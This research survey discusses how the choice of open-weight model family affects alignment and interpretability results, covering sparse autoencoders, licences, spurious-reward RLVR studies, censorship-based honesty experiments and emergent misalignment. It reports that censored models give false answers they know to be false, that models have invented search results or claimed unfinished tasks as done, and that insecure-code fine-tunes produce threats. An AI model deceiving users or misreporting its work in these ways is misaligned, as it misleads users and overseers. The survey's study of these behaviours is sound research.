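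A model family with several sizes lets researchers vary scale while keeping most other things similar. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, trained models so that their internal arrangement of moral concepts came closer to human judgements. They used Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to test the effect of scale, and gpt-oss-20b to test the method on a different architecture. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 26.2% to 14.7% on the smallest Qwen3 and from 19.0% to 13.7% on the largest. On gpt-oss-20b it fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. That model already refused so many requests that it had little room to improve, so it is a poor choice for comparing safety methods by this measure.

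### Sparse autoencoders and who makes them

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes, is that a layer represents more concepts than it has numbers, so the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes a layer's activations $x$ for one token, turns them into a much longer list $c$, and then rebuilds the original:

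$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=Dc+b'$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $M$ and $D$ and the offsets $b$ and $b'$ so that $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ while only a few entries of $c$ are nonzero. Each entry of $c$ is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is most active. A transcoder is a related tool that predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input, also through a sparse list.

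Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a model is expensive, so a group may choose a model because a set has already been published for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) was an early large set, and its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2's autoencoders come in versions with targets of about 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150 active features per token, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

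A group at Fudan University in Shanghai made the main set of autoencoders for Llama, called Llama Scope. It turns the 4,096 numbers in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B into about 32,000 or 128,000 features. Alibaba's own Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, both dense and mixture-of-experts. An independent researcher has also published transcoders for four sizes of Qwen3. *RouterInterp* used another outside researcher's autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b. The interpretability company Goodfire made autoencoders for DeepSeek-R1.

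These tools keep older models in use. Three 2026 papers on features used Llama-3.1-8B when it was about two years old: *Beyond a Bag of Features*, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. The last of these tested feature labels on Gemma-3-27B across languages and rewordings, then repeated the main analysis on Llama with Llama Scope. The overall pattern held, and this was a fairly demanding check because the model, the autoencoder training method and the number of features were all different.

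An autoencoder is trained on the activations of one version of a model. Fine-tuning shifts those activations, so a group that fine-tunes should measure how well the autoencoder still reconstructs them before using it. In their survey, Barez and colleagues discuss other problems with autoencoders, such as features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change with the random seed used in training. Casademunt and colleagues tried an autoencoder on their censored models and found no evidence that it was effective at recovering the suppressed facts.

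### Licences and training data

Licences for "open" models differ in what they allow. In October 2026 Lambert classed DeepSeek's MIT licence and the Apache 2.0 licence of Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 as permissive, meaning users may modify and redistribute the models if they keep the notice. Llama's licence adds a policy on acceptable uses, and Llama 4's also requires "Llama" in the name of any derivative and the words "Built with Llama". Gemma 1 to 3 also have use restrictions, and Google may restrict use remotely. The Gemma Scope 2 interpretability tools cover Gemma 3 but not Gemma 4, so researchers who choose Gemma 3 for these tools accept the older terms.

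Other terms rarely affect a university. Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in revenue. Use restrictions are more of a problem for alignment researchers, who sometimes make a model behave badly on purpose and publish the weights for others to study. It is unclear how a policy against harmful uses applies to such a model, and Lambert notes that many of these terms have never come before a court.

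Tools and datasets have their own licences. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists Gemma Scope 2 under a Creative Commons licence and Llama Scope's transcoders under Apache 2.0. The researchers relied on the author's permission to use one set of transcoders.

You can't learn what a model was trained on from its licence. Meta's Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave it 44 on an index that also counts transparency about training data and methods. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored the same. If an experiment depends on knowing where a behaviour came from, or whether the model had already seen the test questions, a fully open model such as Olmo 3 is the safer choice. Barez and colleagues discuss OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training text that match a model's output word for word. Nobody outside Alibaba could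 build the same tool for Qwen, because it would require access to Qwen's training text.

In late 2026 the six families compared as follows.

| Family | Sizes | Base models | Interpretability tools and makers | Licence | Training data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | 1B–405B, dense | Yes, except 3.3 | Llama Scope for 3.1 8B (Fudan) | Custom, with use restrictions | No |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 0.6B–397B, dense and mixture-of-experts | For most sizes | Qwen-Scope (Alibaba), transcoders (outside researcher) | Apache 2.0 | No |
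| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 671B, mixture-of-experts | Yes | Autoencoders for R1 (Goodfire) | MIT | No |
| Gemma 3 | 270M–27B, dense | Yes | Gemma Scope 2 (Google) | Custom, with use restrictions | No |
| gpt-oss | 20B and 120B, mixture-of-experts | No | Autoencoders for 20B (outside researcher) | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B, dense | Yes, with intermediate versions | No set as broad as Gemma's | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

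Qwen suits the widest range of experiments, which probably explains much of its popularity. Gemma 3 is better for work on features. DeepSeek's own models are hard to justify for a first experiment on model internals, because a group would spend most of its budget on memory.

### EMERGE's selection rule

All these criteria leave researchers free to pick whichever model gives the most striking result. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) limited that freedom by writing down a selection rule beforehand for EMERGE, their benchmark for emergent misalignment. From each of four model families in which earlier studies had found the effect, they took the newest dense instruct model with 4 to 70 billion parameters as of September 2026.

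| Family | Model the rule selected | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 |
| Gemma | Gemma-4-31B | April 2026 |
| Mistral | Ministral-3-14B | December 2025 |
| Llama | Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 |

They then added two older Qwen models and two older Gemma models to compare sizes.

Anyone can check that the group followed its rule. The Llama model it selected is still 20 months older than the Qwen model and more than twice its size. Meta had a newer candidate, Muse Glimmer, which came out on August 10, 2026 with 30 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Raschka confirms in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that it is dense. Meta did not call it Llama, but a rule based on developers instead of family names would probably have selected it.

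Domingues and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models because a LoRA adapter on one feed-forward network is hard to compare with adapters on many experts. For Meta and Mistral, this meant testing a weaker dense model instead of the flagship. The exclusion did not prevent a similar problem with Qwen3.8-27B, which is dense but uses ordinary attention to move information between tokens in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the adapters did not modify. Fine-tuning barely changed this model's behaviour, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that the adapters' limited reach may be why. A rule for choosing a model for an adapter experiment should therefore state which parts of the model the adapter must reach.

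Testing more models also leaves fewer resources for repeating each run. Eight models and 13 datasets required 104 fine-tuning runs, and the group had the resources for only one random seed for each.

### Choosing a family for its censorship

Researchers sometimes choose a model family because of its peculiarities. To test methods for detecting dishonesty, they need a model that gives false answers despite having the correct information. They have usually trained a model to conceal something, but trained-in concealment may be unusually easy to detect. Casademunt and colleagues instead used Qwen3, which already gave false answers without researchers training it to do so for an experiment. It often answers falsely about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, but it occasionally answers correctly, so it has at least some of the information.

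GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics. Qwen3-32B answered each one five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used ten to tune the methods and 90 to test them. The scoring ranked a false answer below a refusal, so the selected questions tend to draw falsehoods rather than refusals. The answer key has more than 1,500 facts, which came from GPT-4.1-mini and were checked by a Google model. A Google model also scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness.

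Three methods did best on the small models. In plain-text continuation, the model completes a document that contains a censored AI's answer followed by the start of an unbiased AI's answer. Few-shot prompting puts 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real question. Honesty fine-tuning trains the model on honest replies about other subjects. GPT-4.1-mini had an average honesty score of 94.0.

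| Model | No intervention | Plain-text continuation | Few-shot prompting | Honesty fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 62.9 | 66.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.2 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 | 82.6 | 76.9 | Not tried |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 75.6 | 50.5 | Not tried |

A third large model, MiniMax-M2.5, rose from 26.9 to 74.6 with few-shot prompting. So the two prompting methods also worked on models from two other developers, and worked better on them than on the small Qwen3 models. No method removed every falsehood. With plain-text continuation, the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that contradicted at least one fact in the key fell from 37.6% to 5.6%.

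The group also tested lie detection on the two small models. When each model judged its own answers, presented as another model's, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false answers) was 86.3% for Qwen3-32B and 83.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1-mini, which the paper treats as an upper bound, reached 91.8% and 96.3% on the same answers. The paper describes self-classification as close to that bound, which is fair for the larger model but generous for the smaller one, which flagged 29% of truthful answers as lies. Linear probes reached 71.3% and 82.7%. All these figures exclude answers on which the measures of honesty disagreed, so lie detection would be harder in real use.

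This censorship resembles other dishonesty in that the model contains the correct information, but ordinary questions often fail to bring it out. Although the fine-tuning data contained nothing about the sensitive topics, fine-tuning raised the share of facts recovered from the 8-billion-parameter model over ten attempts at each question from 26% to 73%. The probes were trained on pairs of identical answers about unrelated subjects, where only the user's instruction differed (one asked for accurate information, the other for false). They still identified many of the false answers.

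The differences limit how far the results apply to other cases. Censorship covers a known list of topics, and outsiders can check the answers against known facts. The paper's own examples of dishonesty in leading models concern what the model did in one conversation, so no list of topics would predict them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, and OpenAI's o3 claimed to have finished tasks it had not done. The document used for plain-text continuation also describes a censored Chinese AI, so whoever wrote it already knew what kind of falsehood to expect.

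Censorship also doesn't require the model to plan or to adapt its answers to avoid discovery. Few-shot prompting helped even when the examples were random chats unrelated to truthfulness, which suggests that much of its effect came from weakening a habit tied to the start of a conversation. A model that concealed something in pursuit of a goal might not reveal it so easily.

The behaviour also depends on the weights, and a distilled model may lack it. Casademunt and colleagues considered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B but dropped it because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1. It may have done so because it began as an uncensored Llama. They attribute Qwen's false answers to training meant to suppress the topics, but official accounts of those topics in the pretraining text could also have contributed. Alibaba has not published the data needed to distinguish the two causes.

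## Results that come from one family's training

Qwen's censorship is easy to recognise as specific to one group of models. Other effects of a family's training can be mistaken for facts about language models in general until someone repeats the experiment on another family. The best documented case concerns mathematical reasoning, not alignment. About half a dozen other groups have re-examined the original result, and they still disagree about its cause.

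### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The case involves reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The researcher needs problems with known final answers but no worked solutions. Training repeats these steps a few hundred times:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often 16.
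2. A program extracts the final answer from each and compares it with the known one. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group.
4. It changes the weights so that the tokens in better answers become more likely and the tokens in worse answers less likely.

Most of these studies use GRPO, a version of the method that DeepSeek introduced. In step 3, GRPO gives answer $i$ the advantage

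$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, the group has no effect.

GRPO also uses clipping to limit how much one batch of answers can change the model. It divides a token's new probability by its old one. Once this ratio goes above 1.2 for a token in a good answer, or below 0.8 for a token in a bad one, that token no longer contributes to the update.

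### Random rewards that improved Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, with several defective rewards, including one equivalent to a coin toss. Coin-toss rewards make the advantages pure noise, so nobody would expect them to improve the model's mathematics. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

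| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | A most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards. Llama and Olmo models gained little or got worse with random or incorrect rewards, and the two Olmo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues also reran two published training methods that use very little supervision. Both worked on Qwen and, with few exceptions, failed on the other families. A group that tested a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math could therefore have reported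 a 20-point gain that random rewards would also have produced.

Much of the gain seemed to come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers and predicting its output, although nothing ran the code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of them right, against 28.0% of the others. After training with defective rewards, it wrote code about 90% of the time or more. Forcing it to begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4.

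Code can't be the whole explanation, because incorrect rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B just as much on MATH-500 when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from every answer containing Python. Results on AIME, a difficult American school competition, suggested that the models may have seen some test questions in training. Random and incorrect rewards each added about 10 points on the 2024 questions, but the defective rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on the 2025 questions, which came out after all the models. Each year has only 30 questions, so this is weak evidence.

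### Memorised test questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for it by cutting questions short and having models continue the text. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received the first 40% of a question about perfect powers. It wrote the rest word for word and then solved the problem. From the same opening, Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors.

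The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing text exactly when it had the first 60% of a question.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Given incomplete MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. These figures are very hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included the questions, especially since the effect disappears on tests newer than the model.

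Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in anyone's training data. These combined random integers, fractions, squares and cubes in up to 20 steps. The answers were often long decimals, so an exact match was rare, and the group used a graded reward for a model's answer $a$ when the right answer was $b$:

$$r=1-\tfrac12\min(|a-b|,1)-\tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

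where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300, once with five-step and once with ten-step problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. When the group rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

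The researchers concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from contamination and not from general mathematical strength. However, their experiment does not rule out mathematical strength as the main cause. Long decimal arithmetic is a different kind of task from MATH-500, as well as a newer one, and it may offer fewer useful habits for training to amplify.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for the memorised answers inside the model. Two of the researchers work at Alibaba. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with defective rewards. On MATH-500, the trained model assigned a higher probability to the correct answers than before, but a lower probability to the full text of question and answer. Llama and Olmo assigned a lower probability to both after training, as one would expect if bad rewards merely damage a model.

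They also copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the trained model's correct answers. Copying worked well up to layer 20 but much less well from layer 21 on. They think the model begins to recall a stored answer in layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, they could raise or lower the model's score on contaminated tests. Llama showed no such pattern. Qwen3-8B completed truncated questions much as the older Qwen did, so the problem continued into the newer generation.

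The neuron experiment is good evidence that recall contributes to the gains, but the group's choice of examples weakens the case that recall explains all of them. The group counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include any question the model began to answer correctly for another reason. It also chose MinervaMath as a contaminated test because scores there rose so much, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed only about one of the 272 truncated MinervaMath questions.

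### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model's starting score was too low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, and base models have usually not learned the chat template, the fixed set of markers and instructions that a developer wraps around each message. Wu and colleagues measured 50.6% on MATH-500 with Alibaba's official template and 72.2% without it. Random rewards added 21.4 points to the original 49.4%, for a total of 70.8%, which is no better than leaving out the template. Correct rewards brought the model to 78.5%, which is better than leaving out the template. The two groups' set-ups differ slightly, but not enough to make this comparison meaningless.

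Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model scored 68.8% when a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text came before each question. Better formatting explains only a little of this 19-point rise in accuracy, because the share of answers that the scoring program could read rose by only 5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model when that model has a few worked examples in its prompt.

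In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues propose clipping as the explanation for the gains from random rewards. Random rewards have an average advantage of zero, so without clipping their effects should cancel out over time. Clipping upsets this balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, while a token with a probability of 0.02 meets its limit at 0.024. Training on random rewards therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Writing Python was one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math, and strengthening it helped, but Llama had no comparable habit. With clipping switched off, random rewards gave no gain on average, although a few runs improved by chance.

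Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this account. In their runs on the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large. Accuracy often rose with clipping off. They found that clipping lowers the model's entropy, making its answers more predictable. This can help a model that is usually right and harm one that is usually wrong.

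They propose that stronger models benefit more. Suppose $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct. On average, random rewards destroy

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

of the signal that should favour the correct answers. Above 50% accuracy this loss shrinks as the model improves. But the expression also equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided. A strong model loses less because it had less to lose, which may explain why its training is steadier but does not explain why its accuracy rises.

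Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B and in a distilled Llama, and argue that the effect is therefore not limited to contaminated Qwen-Math models. However, QwQ is another Alibaba model, and DeepSeek had trained the distilled Llama on outputs of R1. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the Llama models are contaminated. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers more persuasive evidence, since random or otherwise defective rewards helped a Llama model on two tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, though on no others.

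The strongest evidence against contamination as the only cause comes from OLMo-2-7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the model from different points in its training, using synthetic mathematics problems that could not have leaked. Random rewards did little for versions from general pretraining, but began to help in versions from mid-training, a later stage that uses less data, chosen more carefully.

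In one experiment, the group trained two of these versions on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the answers came from the earlier version, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When they came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. Neither the quality of the answers nor luck in the rewards can explain the difference, so it must come from what the later version had learned. In another experiment, the group replaced the questions with random tokens. One run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run improved much without that instruction. These are the best of many runs, and the average gains are much smaller. Mid-training may also have included similar problems, which would be a milder kind of leakage.

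| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it does not account for |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Exact completion of old questions, and weak gains on AIME 2025 and fresh arithmetic | Gains on MinervaMath and on Olmo's synthetic problems |
| Prompt format | Large gains from a change of prompt alone | Exact completion of questions, and gains beyond the best prompt |
| Clipping | More Python and higher scores in Qwen2.5-Math, and little gain in Llama | Runs that improved with clipping off |
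| Model strength | Gains in QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama | Different gains from identical answers and rewards |

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Accounts of the first study's prompt also conflict. Chen and colleagues write that it lacked the instruction to put the final answer in a box, but the June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* lists that instruction as part of the default prompt. Several of the causes probably operate together. Contamination of MATH-500 in Qwen2.5 is well established, but it is unclear how much of the 21.4-point gain it explains. Judging whether a result transfers doesn't require knowing that share, because under every proposed explanation the gain depends on what the model had learned beforehand.

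### Templates, distillation and earlier training

A family's history can also affect results through the template that formats its prompts. If a researcher supplies no system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), Qwen2.5-Math's template inserts Alibaba's own. Shao and colleagues noticed this in another group's evaluation code, which specified no system prompt for any model. Code that treats every family the same way may therefore give one of them extra instructions. The size of a template's effect also varies by model. The official template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.6 points but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by only 4.8, and the Llama base model has no template.

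Scoring programs can have similar quirks. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which examines how much of RLVR's gain on other subjects comes only from answer format, describes one in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code. If a multiple-choice question needs a letter and the code has extracted something else, it searches the text again for a letter, so it can accept an answer that a stricter program would mark wrong.

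Distillation can make a model behave unlike the family it is named after. Random rewards tended to make ordinary Llama models worse, but in one run without clipping, Chen and colleagues found that random rewards raised the score of DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. Similarly, if a developer distils its small models from a larger one, a result that holds at three sizes may reflect the large model's behaviour copied into the two smaller ones. Distillation from closed American models could link different families in the same way.

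Undisclosed post-training can hide an effect as well as create one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct barely improved with any reward, even correct ones. Shao and colleagues suspect that Alibaba's own reinforcement learning had already produced the gains their training could offer. A group that tried a good new method only on these models might wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B had also been trained with RLVR, on a known dataset, but it still improved somewhat with correct rewards. Without Alibaba's training data, outside researchers cannot tell whether earlier reinforcement learning or something else kept the Qwen models from improving.

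### Checks before believing a result

The easiest check is to try several prompts on the untrained model, with and without the chat template, and compare the trained model with the untrained model's best result. The same check applies to alignment research. In the censorship study, plain-text continuation made Qwen3-32B more honest without any training, so a new honesty method that beat only the official template might have done no better than plain-text continuation.

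Four other checks follow from the mathematics studies.

| Check | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Use in alignment experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated-question test | Test questions that the model has memorised word for word | Paraphrased or merely similar training data | Works for published sets of prompts |
| Random-reward control | Gains that do not depend on what the reward measures | Why the gains occurred | Works widely, with a suitable substitute for the reward |
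| Fresh test set | Scores that depend on old questions | Whether a lower score comes from lost memorisation or from harder questions | Works, but scoring is harder |
| Fully open model as comparison | Which stage of training, and possibly which data, produced an effect | What is in Qwen's or Llama's data | Works if the open model shows the behaviour |

The truncated-question test should use the base model where one exists. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 questions from their first 60%, while the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4%. Post-training may have left the questions memorized but made the model less likely to continue a text, so a low score for a chat model is weak evidence that it was not trained on them. Cutting the questions early also helps. Even Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 80% of each, because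 so little text was missing.

For a set of harmful requests such as HarmBench, the test can show that a model has seen the requests, but not whether the developer trained it to refuse them or whether it would refuse a new request of the same kind. New requests are a better test of that, but they have no answer key, so a person or another model must judge the replies, and the judge needs checking too.

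The random-reward control is the most useful of the four for alignment because its logic applies to almost any method. The researcher replaces the ingredient that is supposed to matter with noise and changes nothing else. This could mean shuffling a probe's labels, replacing a direction added to the activations with a random one of the same length, or fine-tuning on harmless data of the same size and format as the harmful data. The last control would expose the adapter effect that Zolfaghari found. For the Beihang group's honesty repair, the control would be to restore a random fifth of the parameters. Such a control needs several runs, since Chen and colleagues saw random rewards help in some runs and fail in others with the same settings.

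Comparison with a fully open model is the only one of these checks that can trace an effect to its source, as the experiments on Olmo's checkpoints began to do. It can help explain emergent misalignment, which Olmo shows, but not behaviour that Olmo lacks, such as Qwen's censorship.

Before it commits to a model, a group can start with the checks that require no training, which are trying other prompts and truncating the questions. A random-reward control takes longer. One RLVR run in *Spurious Rewards* took about 24 hours on eight data-centre GPUs, so a control with five repeats would take five days on the same machine.

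## Repeating an experiment across families and sizes

Emergent misalignment is useful for judging transfer because several groups have looked for it in many open-weight models and reached conclusions that appear to conflict. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to someone who wanted money quickly. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had picked because they brought out interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

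### Insecure code in 12 open models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the effect in 12 open-weight models from four families, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model with LoRA adapters, one on insecure code and one on secure code. Both versions then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each. The sentences covered eight subjects, such as deception and power-seeking, and could be finished harmlessly. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship", and the insecure-code version finished it with a threat at gunpoint.

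Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment is the difference between the two versions' average scores:

$$\Delta=\bar{s}_{\text{secure}}-\bar{s}_{\text{insecure}}$$

The secure-code version is needed because fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's alignment a little. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training with a second random seed, which changes random details such as the order of the examples. They called the effect consistent if $\Delta$ was significantly above zero both times. In the table, an asterisk marks values that differ from zero with a p-value below 0.05.

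| Model | Version | Δ, first seed | Δ, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.07 | Missing |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Base | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-4B | Instruct | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-30B | Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B | Instruct | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | Instruct | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| gpt-oss-20b | Instruct | −1.46 | −0.48 |
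| gpt-oss-120b | Instruct | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Instruct | 3.06* | 4.42* |

Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect on both seeds. GPT-4o also showed it: on the eight original questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. Across all 13 models, the effect tended to be larger in larger models (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). This correlation relies on an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not published its size. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a model needs more than about 200 billion parameters before the effect appears reliably.

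They also propose stopping the training early as a remedy. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, they found an intermediate version that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Of the two consistently affected models, DeepSeek-V3.1 benefited more from early stopping than Qwen3-235B. Under hostile instructions such as a request to be evil, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained version (52–53%) and far above the secure-code version (21–27%). With the "evil" instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). Testing only on DeepSeek would have made early stopping look more effective than the Qwen results justify.

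### Separating size from family

Two models out of 12 is 17%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 48%, so the effect could be rare among open models or occur in nearly half of them. The interval also assumes that the 12 are a random sample of independent models, but three are versions of Llama 3.1 and two are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. One of the 12 has no second seed, so it could not have qualified as consistent.

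The count also depends on one borderline result. On its first seed, the Llama-3.1-70B base model had a $\Delta$ of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.051, while Qwen3-235B qualified with a $\Delta$ of 1.02. With a slightly smaller p-value, Llama would have been the third consistent model, and there would have been no threshold at 200 billion parameters.

A missing asterisk is also not always evidence that the effect is absent. The p-values for gpt-oss-20b imply a standard error of about 1 point, five times that of the small Llama instruct model. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that consisted of code, which may have left few for gpt-oss-20b. The data from its second seed are consistent with a true $\Delta$ of 1.6, which is larger than the effect in Qwen3-235B.

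The significance tests also account only for variation among one trained model's answers, not for variation between training runs. With Llama-3.3-70B, the insecure version did slightly worse than the secure version on one seed and significantly better on the other. Training on insecure code is unlikely to have improved the model's behavior, so chance differences between training runs are probably larger than the tests assume.

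The correlation with size has a different weakness because size and family overlap in the study. Every DeepSeek model has 671 billion parameters, and no Llama model has more than 70 billion. If something in DeepSeek's training made its models susceptible at any size, the correlation would look much the same. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge this, and add that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone could account for the correlation.

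Comparisons within a family avoid the problem, but there are few of them. Among Qwen instruct models, the average $\Delta$ rises from 0.0 at 4 billion parameters to 0.3 at 30 billion and 1.1 at 235 billion. This is the study's best evidence that size matters. The average also rises among Llama base models, from 0.1 to 1.5, but it does not rise among Llama instruct models between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

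Size is confounded with two other properties. All three models that showed the effect on only one seed are base models, so whether a model is a base model may matter. Every model above 70 billion parameters is a mixture-of-experts model. Schreiber and Goldstein count all of a model's parameters, but DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only about 37 billion per token, fewer than a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so ranking the models by active parameters would change their order.

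The most informative addition would be Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large, dense model from a family whose smaller instruct models showed no effect. A clear effect there would support size as the cause, while a precise result near zero would point to the family's training or the architecture. Testing Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct alongside it would give three sizes from one generation. The 405B model's weights need 810 GB of memory at 16 bits, more than a typical server has, so most groups would have to use a hosted training service or round the weights to lower precision.

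Testing a small DeepSeek model would also help separate the effect of family from that of size. If family is the cause, the model should show the effect despite being small. The popular distilled models are unsuitable because they are built on Qwen and Llama. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 16 billion parameters, is DeepSeek's own model, but it is from an older generation, so a null result would be hard to interpret.

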